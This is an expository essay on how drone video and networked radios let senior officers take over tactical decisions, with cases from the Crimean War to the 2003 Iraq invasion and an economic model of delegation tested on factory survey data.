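# How Live Surveillance and Networked Communications Move Command Decisions Upward

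## Mission command and what networks were expected to do for it

Mission command is a way of running a military force in which a superior sets the purpose and limits of an action and subordinates choose how to carry it out. The United States Army teaches it as its standard approach. Since the 1990s, American forces have built communications that let a distant headquarters watch a small unit on live video, follow its vehicles on a digital map and talk to its leader as events happen. Officers and scholars have argued ever since about how this affects delegation. Some expected junior leaders to gain freedom because they would know what was happening around them, while others expected them to lose it because generals who could see a platoon could also try to command it.

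### Why the Army delegates

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), which sets out current American doctrine, defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Because delegation depends on the situation, commanders keep some decisions for themselves and may exercise tighter control when the risk is high, when troops lack training, or when many units have to act in close sequence. When they do delegate, command is decentralized, meaning that the people closest to events have the authority to decide.

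The commander's intent is meant to keep a force coordinated when its members make decisions separately. It is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. Subordinates rely on it when their orders no longer fit events. The Army wants soldiers two levels down to remember it easily, and considers anything longer than a brief paragraph probably too long. The intent also limits subordinates' freedom, since a captain may change the method but not the aim. If the captain gets it wrong, the colonel who delegated the decision is still responsible.

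One reason for working this way is that, in the Army's view, subordinate leaders often understand a battle better than the people above them. A captain on the spot can see how deep the mud is and how tired the drivers are. The other classic reason is delay, since an order may be out of date when it arrives. The Army quotes a rule from its 1905 regulations to avoid detailed instructions when orders will take a considerable time to arrive and the situation may change in the meantime, or when the sender cannot fully foresee the circumstances.

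That rule is conditional. A drone over the captain and a good radio in her vehicle remove most of the delay and some of the ignorance. If an argument for delegation rests on slow messages, it weakens as messages get faster.

Better links do much less to weaken another of the manual's arguments, that no single person can keep up with the number of decisions combat requires. A camera gives a general more to watch in the same number of hours. Time he spends on one company's problem also takes away from planning later operations, which the Army regards as the proper work of higher headquarters.

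Under the Army's current rule, a subordinate's freedom to act alone depends partly on how reliable communications are. A subordinate whose orders no longer make sense should, if time permits, report the new situation and recommend a course of action. A subordinate who cannot reach the commander, or who would lose a fleeting chance by waiting, must depart from the orders. In cases of doubt, the Army prefers action, provided it stays within the commander's intent. This gives subordinates broad license when the radio is unreliable, but a constant link nearly always leaves time for a call, so the same rule could produce a habit of asking first. The Army's answer is that commanders should assume communications will be disrupted and write orders that still work without them.

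### The network-centric prediction

Network-centric warfare is the American doctrine of the 1990s that linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one network makes a force faster and more effective. Arthur Cebrowski, a Navy vice admiral, and John Garstka launched it in a magazine article, *Network Centric Warfare* (1998). They predicted a move away from grinding an enemy down and toward a quicker style of fighting, in which units would organize themselves from the bottom up to meet the commander's intent. Alberts, Garstka and Stein set out the doctrine more fully in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), a book from a Pentagon research program on command and control. They wrote that nobody was yet an expert and that the concept was more "a state of mind than a concrete reality".

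Their prediction is a chain of steps, and any of the steps could fail while the others held.

A ship that fights on its own can shoot only at what its own radar has found. If several ships and aircraft pool their radar data over a network, one ship can fire at a missile that only another ship or aircraft has detected.

The pooled data feed a common operational picture, a shared digital display of where friendly and enemy forces are. The U.S. Army lets users tailor the display to their needs, so a company and a division may see different views of the same data. The common picture is meant to produce shared awareness, in which units in different places understand the situation in roughly the same way, but a display cannot guarantee that they will.

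The whole case for more initiative at lower levels depends on self-synchronization, in which units use the shared picture to coordinate with each other without waiting for orders from above. Alberts and colleagues say this requires at least two well-connected units, shared awareness, a set of rules describing the desired outcome in various situations, and something useful that the units can do for each other. In their fuel example, sensors in tanks could report consumption in near real time, and a supply unit with access to the figures and an agreed rule about when to move could send fuel forward before anyone asked for it. *Self-Synchronization, the Future Joint Force and the United States Army's Objective Force*, by Costanza, traces the idea to complexity theory, particularly work on how order can arise among many interacting parts without central direction.

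The final benefit in this chain is speed. By 2001 the Defense Department was presenting the same sequence to Congress. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the sequence is that networking improves information sharing, sharing improves awareness, awareness makes self-synchronization possible and speeds up command, and all this "dramatically" raises mission effectiveness.

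Alberts and colleagues' main evidence was Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, which the Navy ran alongside an exercise in Korea in October 1998. The task was to stop hundreds of North Korean boats carrying special operations troops. Army helicopters, patrol planes, gunships and carrier aircraft shared one operational picture and coordinated their efforts from the bottom up. Alberts and colleagues reported that this could cut the number of boats getting through by a factor of ten and finish the job in half the usual time. Some of the forces were simulated, and the task probably suited bottom-up coordination unusually well, since there was presumably little disagreement about what to do with an enemy boat. A greater limitation is that the experiment was set up to let units coordinate, so it could not show whether senior officers with the same picture would leave those units alone in a real war.

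### Two predictions from the same equipment

David Alberts and colleagues were certain they were offering junior leaders more freedom. Units that already knew the situation would need less detailed orders, so commanders could send only their broad intent. Responsibility would move down, and layers of headquarters would disappear. The old rule of thumb limited a superior's span of control, the number of subordinates he directs, to about five, and they thought information technology could raise that limit. Alberts later expressed this promise in the title of a book with Richard Hayes, *Power to the Edge* (2003). The edge is the part of an organization in direct contact with events.

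Yet the 1999 book also contains much of the opposite case. It argues that with junior leaders doing more, high-level commanders would have time to monitor events and remove problems quickly, "perhaps even before the actor entities [the units doing the fighting] realize they exist". A headquarters that fixes a company's problem before the company knows about it has made the decision itself instead of delegating it.

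The authors also describe, with approval, a Navy air-defense network called the Cooperative Engagement Capability. In one mode, its commander centrally controls every connected weapon and chooses when to engage each target and with what. Central control may well be right for that job, but the Army's point about volume also applies at sea. One commander could face too many decisions too quickly, so the designers added a second mode that matches weapons to targets automatically.

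In another passage, Alberts and colleagues observe that the separate tactical, operational and strategic levels of war exist because of limits on communication and span of control, and that relaxing those limits will change how responsibility is divided among the levels. They do not say there which way responsibility would shift.

Critics of the doctrine said decisions would move up the chain of command. They argued that senior officers had delegated partly because they lacked information and communications were slow. A senior officer who can see a unit and reach its leader within a second is able to intervene, and having to answer for the outcome is a strong reason to do so. P. W. Singer calls an officer who gives in to this temptation a "tactical general".

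An invented example illustrates the disagreement. A company has orders to secure a river crossing before dawn so that the rest of its battalion can pass by noon. The order names a ford, but rain has raised the water, and the captain stops. Her scouts report a farm bridge two kilometers south that might bear the vehicles. Battalion, brigade and division all have the drone feed, the positions of her vehicles and a radio link to her. Company-level equipment for such a network is no longer unusual. DefenseScoop's *next generation command and control* coverage includes a mechanized infantry captain coordinating with her company on a networked device at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The example concerns only the first company's choice of site, not the movement of the whole battalion across the river. The U.S. Army lists "wet gap crossings" among the operations that a higher headquarters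 may run more centrally, because so many units have to move in step.

If the network-centric prediction is right, the captain checks the picture, sees that a neighboring company is close enough to cover the bridge, and turns south. The neighbor notices her vehicles turning and moves to cover them. The engineers have the same picture and know the aim, so they send their equipment to the bridge as well. The captain reports what she is doing, and staff at three headquarters watch, but nobody above her issues an order.

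If the critics are right, three headquarters see a captain's column of stationary vehicles. Battalion asks her for a report. While she is giving it, the brigade commander, who knows the ford only from a map, radios her to try it anyway. Someone at division has spotted a truck near the bridge and wants her to hold until an analyst has looked at the video. The captain now has two conflicting instructions and an unfinished report. The neighboring company stays where it is because it assumes someone senior is handling the matter.

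### Seeing, speaking and deciding

Both versions of the river example have the same drone, map and radios, so the equipment alone cannot explain the difference. People who call a force "connected" tend not to distinguish between who can see, who can speak to whom, and who may decide.

Seeing depends on which headquarters receive the drone feed and whether the captain receives it too. Speaking depends on the routes that messages take. The U.S. Army separates command channels, which follow the chain of command, from staff and technical channels, which carry planning information, status reports and specialist business. It also encourages "crosstalk," in which neighboring commanders settle things between themselves and their superior merely confirms the result, sometimes by saying nothing. Deciding depends on who has authority, which at the river means the authority to choose the crossing site.

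Any of these can change without the others. Division can watch the river without a direct line to the captain. Brigade can have the line and use it only to pass on information, for instance that the drone has found mines on the far bank. Alberts and colleagues recognized part of this when they proposed freeing the flow of information from the chain of command and added in parentheses that they did not mean orders. But in their chain of steps, they assume that authority will move to the units once the units know enough. The critics assume that authority will move to senior commanders once those commanders can see what is happening. Neither conclusion follows from the network itself. Economists have found that in firms, too, tools for informing workers and tools for reaching the boss can push decisions in opposite directions.

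Before its 2019 revision, the U.S. Army's doctrine added to the confusion by using "mission command" to mean the philosophy of delegating, the staff function that supports a commander, or the system of people, networks and command posts through which the commander works. A general could therefore use a "mission command system" to run another officer's company instead of delegating. The Army dropped the term "mission command system" in 2019 after concluding that the multiple meanings of "mission command" had created ambiguity and reduced the idea's importance.

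Clear rules about authority would not fully determine who controls a decision. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A radio can shift real authority without changing formal authority. At the river, the brigade commander can ask the captain why she has stopped without ordering her to do anything. She still has the formal right to choose the site, but if she waits for his reaction to her answer before she moves, he has real authority over the choice.

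## How senior leaders have used live communications to direct distant units

Complaints about distant commanders with fast communications go back to the telegraph, which let ministers and monarchs talk to faraway armies. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) gives an early example from the Crimean War of 1853–56, when generals in England quickly realized they could send daily plans to the front and began doing so.

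In the Crimean War, a telegraph cable reached the Crimea only in April 1855, about six months into the siege of Sevastopol, so London had little time to direct the campaign by telegraph. The messages from London usually came from the war minister, Lord Panmure, who sent a good deal of administrative business along with his advice. The French army offers a clearer example of command from a distance. In early May, an allied fleet sailed to capture Kerch, a port on the Russian supply route. Napoleon III was telegraphing a different plan from Paris, and General Canrobert, who commanded the French army, called his ships back. He gave up the command within two weeks. His successor, General Pélissier, sent the expedition out again, took Kerch, and went on to ignore many of the emperor's telegrams.

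Napoleon III could see nothing of the siege. He had the same cable link to both generals and the same formal authority over them, but Canrobert let him decide and Pélissier mostly did not. His actual control still depended heavily on which general received his orders.

By the 1960s, commanders could observe a battle from a helicopter. In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld describes how an American company commander fighting on the ground in Vietnam might have his battalion commander circling above him, with the brigade commander higher up and the division commander higher still. All of them had radios, so several superiors could watch the captain and speak to him at once, though the jungle hid much of the fighting from them. Van Creveld describes this as a common practice but does not count interventions, so his account doesn't show how many captains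 had decisions made for them by superiors overhead.

According to *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005), van Creveld still wanted commanders to have a "directed telescope", a means of examining part of a battle for themselves without burdening the troops. He also wanted them to build units that could work without clear direction. A helicopter can serve as a directed telescope, but not once the colonel in it starts positioning squads.

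In the other famous example of control from above in Vietnam, President Johnson personally selected bombing targets in the North with his advisers. This did not require a live link because they chose the targets before the aircraft took off.

Live voice links to Washington mattered more in May 1975, when Cambodian forces seized an American cargo ship, the *Mayaguez*. Singer writes, in a single sentence, that the commander on the scene received so much advice and so many orders from Washington that he eventually "just turned the radios off". Singer does not name the commander, and the description could fit several people. An Air Force general ran the operation from Thailand, a Marine lieutenant colonel led the assault on the island of Koh Tang, and an airborne command post relayed messages. A Marine on the island who switched off his radios would also have lost his air support. The remark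 may be genuine, but it is mostly evidence that someone was irritated.

Two of Washington's actual interventions are more informative. A pilot following a fishing boat reported that he might be seeing Caucasians aboard. The report reached the White House while President Ford was meeting his advisers, and Ford withheld permission to sink the boat, which was carrying the ship's crew. The next day, with the crew safe, the Joint Chiefs ordered offensive operations to stop. Helicopters carrying a second wave of Marines turned back while the first wave was still under fire on the island, and commanders in the region had to get the decision reversed. The pilot's report gave Ford enough information for his decision, but the Joint Chiefs evidently lacked the knowledge of conditions on the beach that theirs required.

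### The convoy in Kandahar

The Predator, a small unmanned aircraft that can circle for a day while sending video by satellite, allowed a general to watch events and give orders from the other side of the world. The U.S. Air Force had only just armed it with Hellfire missiles when the war in Afghanistan began on October 7, 2001. That night, Predator operators found a convoy that American officials believed was carrying Mullah Mohammed Omar, the leader of the Taliban.

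*How We Missed Mullah Omar* (Whittle, 2014) gives the fullest account of who was where. The Predator watched Omar's compound near Kandahar for two hours. American planners decided not to bomb it because they feared killing innocent people. Then several people came out and drove off in three vehicles, and the Predator followed them into the city at 1:10 a.m. local time. A few minutes later the vehicles stopped at another compound, and some of the people went inside.

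At 2:12 a.m. Major General David Deptula, a senior officer at the air operations center in Saudi Arabia, told his staff to get a direct line to the CIA, whose Virginia campus housed the Predator's crew. Fighter-bombers were due over the target at about 3:10. Deptula then learned that General Tommy Franks, who was running the war from U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) in Tampa, Florida, planned to decide himself whether to bomb the building. Deptula thought the decision belonged to his own superior, Lieutenant General Charles Wald, the air commander.

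While they waited, an unfamiliar voice on a speakerphone said "Cleared to fire." Wald assumed somebody in a surveillance plane was clearing the fighter-bombers to attack and ordered them to stop. The clearance was for the Predator, whose missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) describes as presumed bodyguards. Omar, if he was there, escaped.

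| Place | People | Live video | Link to the Predator's crew | Say over a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA campus, Virginia | Two Air Force operators, CIA analysts | Yes | In the same place | Could fire, but needed approval |
| CENTCOM, Florida | Franks | Yes | Yes, by his account | Held approval, but consulted the defense secretary on the riskiest target |
| Air operations center, Saudi Arabia | Wald, Deptula | Accounts differ | No direct line | Had jets nearby, but no permission to use them |
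| Pentagon | The Air Force chief of staff and, at times, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Yes | None reported | None reported |

Different parties controlled the Predator in different senses. Air Force Captain Scott Swanson and Master Sergeant Jeff Guay flew the aircraft, which belonged to the CIA, while sitting beside a CIA building. According to Kometer, CENTCOM had operational control, rather than the air commander who was supposed to be running the air war. Woods (2015), in *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, quotes Deptula conceding that before the war "there had not been a lot of attention paid" to who was in charge of the Predator.

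The accounts of who ordered the shot are harder to reconcile. In his memoir, as Kometer retells it, Franks takes responsibility. He says he first tried to have the air operations center attack the convoy on the open road, but the center could not set this up quickly enough. After the vehicles stopped in the city, he directed the Predator to fire at one he thought was Omar's. The survivors drove to another building, and Franks asked Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for permission to have jets destroy it. *From Fog to Friction* (Snodgrass, 2012), which also draws on the memoir, says Franks personally arranged for two F/A-18s to drop 500-pound bombs.

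Deptula remembers almost the reverse. He told Kometer that a vehicle blew up without warning while the jets were 20 miles away and the center was asking for permission, with Wald trying to reach Franks by phone. Kometer concludes that Franks's request to attack on the open road probably never reached the air commanders. He also says they could easily have attacked without setting anything up.

Seymour Hersh published an early version in *The New Yorker* within days. The presenter of an interview for CNN's *America Strikes Back* (2001) quoted his report that the CIA "did not have the authority to push the button". According to The Independent, Hersh wrote that Franks raised a legal obstacle to attacking the building and that the Predator was ordered to hit the parked vehicles instead. Franks says that his lawyer agreed to every target. Hersh himself called the exact sequence unclear, according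 to Dawn's *US missed chance to kill Omar* (2001), but some later writers have been less cautious. In *Four-Star Trigger Pullers*, a Naval War College paper, Jamison (2005) cites only Hersh and writes that the convoy left Kabul, which is hundreds of kilometers from Kandahar.

Deptula told Woods that "to this day" there was some uncertainty about who gave the order to fire, and The Intercept (2015), summarizing Woods's book, describes conflicting orders from the CIA, the Air Force, CENTCOM and the White House. Franks probably made the decision. He says he did, he was in a position to know, and a general would not be eager to claim this episode. His account could be true even though nobody in Saudi Arabia recognized the voice that passed the order on.

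Accounts also differ on whether Wald and Deptula could see the live video. Whittle says they could not, and that Wald demanded a live view only after the shot. In Whittle's account, the screen was in a smaller building next door to keep French and Saudi officers from learning about the weapon. Deptula told Woods that he and Wald both watched the missile hit. Whittle's version has more specific physical detail, but Deptula was in the room. If Whittle is right, part of the trouble was that the air commander could not see the video. If Deptula is right, Wald could see it but lacked permission to act. Either way, the general in Saudi Arabia had the jets, but authority rested with the general in Florida.

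Kometer concludes from this that holding authority at a high level can weaken central control. He says that none of the decision-makers knew the whole situation, despite the technology linking them. Franks afterward passed these decisions to his operations chief, who was also in Tampa. He later complained that combat needs one line of authority and that this "goat rope" had involved CENTCOM, the Pentagon, the White House and the CIA.

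It is less clear that faster approval would have killed Omar. Deptula thinks it would have, and he puts the chance that the man they saw was Omar at 98 percent, but nobody has confirmed this. Wald was not surprised that Franks kept the decision. President Bush and Rumsfeld had told Franks before the war that they regarded civilian deaths and damaged mosques as a strategic matter, which gave him a reason to keep the decision himself.

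### Generals on the line in Iraq and Afghanistan

One might expect a four-star general to take an interest in the convoy, since it offered a chance at an enemy leader on the first night of a war. Singer's interviews suggest that senior leaders also intervened in much more routine fighting.

One four-star general described spending two hours watching Predator video of a compound. He saw two insurgent leaders slip inside, then other insurgents coming and going with weapons in the open. He concluded that any civilians inside must know what the compound was for, so he ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. He told the story proudly and without prompting, as an example of how he meant to take personal charge of operations he was responsible for.

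A special operations captain in Iraq was hunting an insurgent who had escaped from a raid when a brigadier general, four levels above him, came on the radio. The general was watching a Predator drone's video feed in Baghdad, and he told the captain where to put his unit and individual soldiers. A battalion commander in Iraq said that four generals (one with four stars, two with three and one with two) told him where to position his units during a battle. Another interviewee said that officers hundreds of miles away chose the roads his vehicle took on raids in Afghanistan.

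Senior commanders could also contradict each other. Three of them gave a Marine officer in Afghanistan different orders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to do nothing beyond patrolling within five miles of his base. He took the town. He was a veteran of the 1991 Gulf War, and Singer thinks this gave him the confidence to risk his career on his choice.

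These interviews are good evidence that such interventions happened. The four-star general's account is especially credible because he saw nothing in it to hide. The captain and the battalion commander had grievances that might have led them to exaggerate, but the interventions they describe are specific and similar.

Singer's handful of anonymous stories is poor evidence of how often senior leaders intervened. It doesn't support his claims that "examples run rampant" and that generals intrude "more and more frequently". An officer is more likely to mention the night a brigadier positioned his soldiers than the nights when nobody called. Estimating a rate would require a sample of operations that senior leaders could watch, with a record of what they said during each one, and Singer had no such sample. He also doesn't report how most of these episodes ended, so readers cannot tell whether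 the brigadier's positions were worse than the captain's.

Repetition has made the evidence look more extensive than it is. Snodgrass adds no new case to show that senior officers intrude on tactical command, but cites Singer for the same captain and the same battalion commander. This retelling also leaves out the two-star general.

### Four air campaigns compared

Michael Kometer, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, came closer to a systematic record in his MIT doctoral dissertation, which compared Desert Storm (Iraq, 1991), Allied Force (Kosovo, 1999), Enduring Freedom (Afghanistan, October 2001 to March 2002) and Iraqi Freedom (March and April 2003). For each war, he examined how politicians controlled commanders, how the commanders worked with each other, how the air operations center came to gather and use information, who decided about missions already in progress, and who carried out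 each part of an attack. His sources included interviews with participants, their notes, logs and briefings, and official reports on lessons learned. He then diagrammed how control at one level affected the others.

His main finding concerns politics as much as equipment. The more detailed the constraints politicians placed on the military, the more tightly the theater commander kept control of strike decisions, and the less the air force coordinated with other forces. Politicians set detailed constraints when their aims were limited and a single bad strike could do more harm than a good one could do good. Sensors and radios then made it practical to enforce those constraints while aircraft were in the air.

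Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reach-Forward* (2002) uses Desert Storm as an example of a war run mostly by objectives and guidance. It reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theater commander, did not watch air strikes in real time or personally approve target lists once the war had started. His air commanders in Riyadh could follow the night's attacks as they happened, and he could presumably have joined them, since his office was a short drive away. After a strike on a Baghdad bunker reportedly killed more than 200 civilians, he began reviewing every target in the city each day during planning, but he still did not intervene in the missions themselves.

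In Kosovo, NATO governments had to approve fixed targets, and they sometimes withdrew approval after the aircraft had taken off. Snodgrass says that General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, also bypassed two subordinate commanders and even matched weapons to targets. Clark did this without the live video that critics usually blame for such micromanagement. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Predator feed did not go to him or leave the theater.

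The Kosovo campaign is also the best evidence in Kometer's study that control can move back down during a war. At first, experienced pilots acting as airborne controllers had authority to identify and approve targets among Serb forces in the field. On April 14, 1999, one of them mistakenly directed an attack on a column of civilian vehicles near Djakovica. The air operations center then tightened the rules and took back much of the authority. Pilots became so cautious that they asked permission more often than the rules probably required, and officers at the center judged nearly every target from a radio description.

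Near the end of the Kosovo war, the Kosovo Liberation Army attacked near Mount Pastrik, and Serb troops had to come out of hiding to defend themselves. Commanders drew a circle on the map and let airborne controllers direct strikes inside it without checking with them first. NATO now had a lot to gain from quick strikes, and targets were easier to identify, though its radios and sensors had not changed much in the preceding few weeks.

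Command in the Afghanistan war was centralized at first. Rumsfeld had to approve strikes on vehicles thought to be carrying senior Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The officer who ran the cell in Saudi Arabia that handled urgent targets told Kometer that getting permission from CENTCOM was usually his biggest hurdle. Franks acknowledged that "it may well be true" that his people had watched a convoy for three and a half hours before a strike in a separate incident near Kandahar.

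Yet ground teams in the same war had a good deal of control over the aircraft supporting them, though this too took some learning. Two special operations teams landed on October 19, but only one brought a trained air controller and equipment for producing precise coordinates. That team had success immediately. The other called for help on October 22 while under fire from across a gorge, and officers in Saudi Arabia tried to work out the enemy's position from descriptions such as "one mile north of my position". They had a B-52 bomb their best guess, and the team reported that the bombs had landed a mile east of the target. The officers moved the aim point more than a mile west, but the team reported that the next bombs landed two miles east. From then on every team brought a controller, and pilots followed the operations center's direction until it handed them over to a team on the ground.

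Kometer's last case, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, does not fit very well with the trend toward "four-star trigger pullers" that Jamison sees in Kosovo and Afghanistan. Between Afghanistan and the invasion, Franks and his subordinate commanders worked on their relationships, the air staff ran three exercises in handling urgent targets, and Franks delegated the targeting process and some of the urgent decisions to the air commander. The President still decided on the first strike against Saddam Hussein, on March 19, which took six and a half hours from tip to bombs. On April 7, another tip about an important target in Baghdad had to go no higher than Franks, and a B-1 dropped its bombs within 45 minutes. The difference in time overstates the benefit of delegation, because the March decision meant rewriting the war plan and no aircraft was in the air when the tip came in.

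Kometer also gives figures for scale, which Singer does not. The official figures for the first phase of the war list 842 urgent or newly found targets (156 in the top category and 686 others) against almost 20,000 strikes in the first month, or roughly 4 percent. One figure counts missions and the other counts aim points, so the true share could be higher. The cell handling urgent targets also directed more than 2,100 attacks in the first 21 days, which is more than the official categories suggest. But a cell of staff officers directing an attack is very different from a four-star general choosing the bomb, and Kometer does not count how often the latter happened.

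His study is also limited to American air campaigns, and he argues that air war differs from land war because pilots already depend on other people for information and coordination, and officers in the rear may know more about what lies ahead. A company commander at a river is in a different position. The four wars also differed in their aims, enemies, commanders and technology, so he cannot isolate the effect of a live feed. Still, the cases make it hard to believe that better communications always pull decisions to the very top, because Franks had at least as much technology in 2003 as in 2001 but delegated more.

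In 2003, some decisions moved down from Franks to the air operations center, while others that many pilots used to make in the cockpit moved up to it. Some pilots took off without a target and waited for the center to send one. Because there were more aircraft than approved targets, they began asking ground troops on other frequencies whether anyone needed their bombs, then called the center for clearance. The officers there usually had no way to identify the target, so they had to refuse or take the pilot's word for it.

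## Why cheaper communication moves decisions upward

Decisions also move upward because subordinates ask for guidance, though most complaints about tactical generals concern seniors who intervene uninvited. The pilots who called the operations center in 2003, for example, were passing decisions up the chain themselves. According to Defense One's *The Army Wants to Let Troops off the ‘Digital Leash’*, a commentary on micromanagement in the U.S. Army, subordinates who once had to manage alone can now ask headquarters for guidance at any time and for any reason.

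Economists have a theory of why a well-run organization might want its people to ask for help more often as asking gets easier. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explained hierarchy as a way to limit how much each worker has to learn. Workers learn to solve the most common problems, and specialists above them solve the rest. If people could always tell who had the answer, they would go straight to that person, as they go to an electrician about a dead socket. When they can't tell, it is easier to take the problem to a boss who knows more than they do.

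*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) reduces this theory to two levels and tests it on factories. It begins with the examples of ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because consulting his government was so difficult. Today he mostly takes instructions, because communication technology has made consultation easier. Nurses now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because information technology has made the necessary knowledge easier to obtain.

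### Knowing versus asking

In the two-level model, each worker faces a stream of problems that someone must solve before work can continue. The kinds of problem range from 0, the most common, to 1, the rarest. A worker learns to solve those from 0 up to some point z and refers the rest to a manager, who can solve them all. A high z therefore means workers have a lot of autonomy.

F(z) is the share of problems a worker can solve after learning up to z. Workers learn the most common problems first, so someone who has learned half the kinds of problem can solve well over half of the problems that arise.

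Learning costs a for the whole range of problems, so a worker who stops at z costs a × z to train. Each referral takes h of a manager's time. A manager has to learn the whole range and also draws a wage, w, so his time costs a + w. Leaving aside the worker's own wage, the firm's cost per worker is:

a × z + h × (1 − F(z)) × (a + w)

The firm picks the z that makes this total smallest. Teaching workers a little more costs a per unit of z. It also saves some referrals, and the saving depends on how often the extra problems come up, which is f(z), the slope of F. So the firm goes on teaching until the cost of the next lesson equals what it saves:

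a = h × f(z) × (a + w)

Suppose the firm installs a better link, which lowers h. Each avoided referral then saves less, so the last few lessons are no longer worth giving. The firm teaches less, z falls, and workers make more referrals.

If *a* falls instead, lessons become cheaper for everyone. The manager's time also gets cheaper, but proportionally less, because his wage is part of its cost. Additional lessons are now worth their price, so *z* rises.

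A manager spends h × (1 − F(z)) of his time on each worker, so his span of control is 1 divided by that amount. Easier learning widens the span because workers ask fewer questions. Easier communication could widen or narrow it, because workers ask more questions but each takes less time.

The captain at the river faced this kind of problem when her scouts found a farm bridge. Her army could teach every captain to judge how much weight a bridge will bear, or it could teach a few engineers and have captains call them. If describing the bridge over a bad radio takes an hour, it makes sense to teach the captains. If she can send a photograph and have an answer in two minutes, the training starts to look like a waste of a captain's time. But if she has a program that estimates the load from a few measurements, she can decide for herself without the training or the call. The same tablet could send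 the photograph or run the program, so we can't infer much about which way decisions will move from the fact that an army has bought tablets.

### A worked example with one leader

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. Let F(z) = 2z − z², so that someone who has learned half the kinds of problem can solve 75 percent of those that come up. Let a manager's wage be 0.8, measured in units of one worker's output. Then f(z) = 2(1 − z), and the firm's best choice is:

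z = 1 − a / (2h(a + w))

The share of problems that workers refer is (1 − z)².

With a = 0.2 and a slow link (h = 0.4), the firm trains workers up to z = 0.75. They refer 6.25 percent of their problems, and one manager can handle 40 workers. Halving h to 0.2 cuts z to 0.50. Workers then refer 25 percent of their problems, four times as many, and each question takes the manager half as long. His time per worker therefore doubles, and he can handle only 20 workers.

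After this change, the firm spends 0.05 less on training each worker and 0.025 more on managers, so its cost per worker falls from 0.175 to 0.15. If it had installed the fast link but kept training workers up to 0.75, the cost would have fallen only to 0.1625. In this model, moving decisions upward is the sensible response to a better link, though critics of tactical generals tend to treat it as a failure of discipline.

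If a then falls to 0.1 as well, z climbs back to about 0.72, and workers refer less than 8 percent of their problems.

The next example has a single leader with 30 subordinates. The table adds a case in which the communication link improves but the subordinates' training does not change.

| Case | h | a | z | Problems referred | Possible span | Load on one leader with 30 subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
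| Slow link | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 6.25% | 40 | 75% of available time |
| Fast link, old training kept | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 6.25% | 80 | 37.5% |
| Fast link, training cut to match | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 25% | 20 | 150% |
| Fast link and cheaper learning | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 7.7% | 65 | 46% |

A firm whose managers are at 150 percent would hire more of them. A crisis with one person in charge does not allow that. Even if this leader never paused, she would have time to answer questions about one problem in six, while her subordinates referred one in four. A third of their questions would go unanswered, and they ask only about problems they cannot solve. (The questions would also start to queue well before she was fully occupied.)

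The second and third rows have the same link, so comparing them shows the effect of what subordinates know. A faster link halves the leader's load if her subordinates know as much as before, but doubles it if the organization responds to the link by teaching them less. In the model, people ask for help only with problems they can't solve themselves. The extra load would therefore build up over the years after the new radios arrived, as people trained for slow links retired and people trained for fast ones replaced them.

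The doubling also owes something to the curve I— no particular force of nature makes F(z) equal 2z − z².

With that curve, halving h always doubles the manager's load. If most referrals instead came from many different rare problems that no firm would teach its workers to solve, a faster link would save the manager more time on those problems than he would spend on the new questions, and his load would fall. The 150 percent figure is therefore a possible result rather than a forecast.

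### What happened in factories

To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues needed to know who made which decisions and what technology each firm had. In the summer of 2006, interviewers from the London School of Economics telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms. The study uses about 1,000 of these interviews, covering 950 firms in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The median plant had 153 employees. The interviewers scored the answers without the managers' knowledge and did not know how well the firms were doing.

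The interviewers asked each plant manager how much he could invest without headquarters' approval, and who made decisions about hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing. They tried to measure real as well as formal authority, so if a manager said that hiring was his decision but headquarters had to sign off, they asked how often it did. Bloom and colleagues put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them. They counted workers as autonomous only if workers mostly controlled both the pace of work and the allocation of tasks, which was true at about 8 percent of plants.

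The technology data came from Harte-Hanks, a marketing company that surveys firms' computers and software and sells the results to suppliers. Bloom and colleagues picked out three technologies:

- Planning software puts a firm's orders, stocks, production and finances into one database. If a supplier of filters has a fire, the manager of an exhaust factory can look up his remaining filters, see which orders are at risk and find another supplier.
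- Design software lets a production team design a part and program the machines that make it, with less help from engineers at headquarters.
- Data networks, in this study, are leased lines and similar links between a firm's sites.

They treated the software as making knowledge easier to get and the networks as making communication easier. Planning software might do both, so they checked with a separate survey of 431 German and Polish firms. On a five-point scale, technology managers gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that the software gave top management better information, and 2.8 to the statement that it sped up communication from the top to employees.

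Planning software was associated with more autonomy for plant managers, by 0.19 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ), while data networks were associated with less, by almost the same amount. These estimates control for industry, country, size, education and the number of computers per employee. The number of computers had no clear relation to autonomy, as one would expect if computers make it easier both to find information and to ask others.

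On the shop floor, design software raised the chance that workers were autonomous by about 10 percentage points, and plant managers who had it had about 28 percent more people reporting directly to them. But only about 3 percent of the firms' plants had design software, so these results rest on very few cases. Networks lowered the chance of worker autonomy by about 4 percentage points, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. They made no visible difference to the number of direct reports.

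Bloom and colleagues call the effects on plant managers substantial, but the effect they calculate for networks is small. A 60 percent increase in the number of plants with networks would lower managers' autonomy by 0.04 standard deviations. They equate this to cutting the share of employees with degrees by about 38 percent, which makes the effect sound bigger than it is. The comparison may mostly mean that degrees have little to do with plant managers' autonomy.

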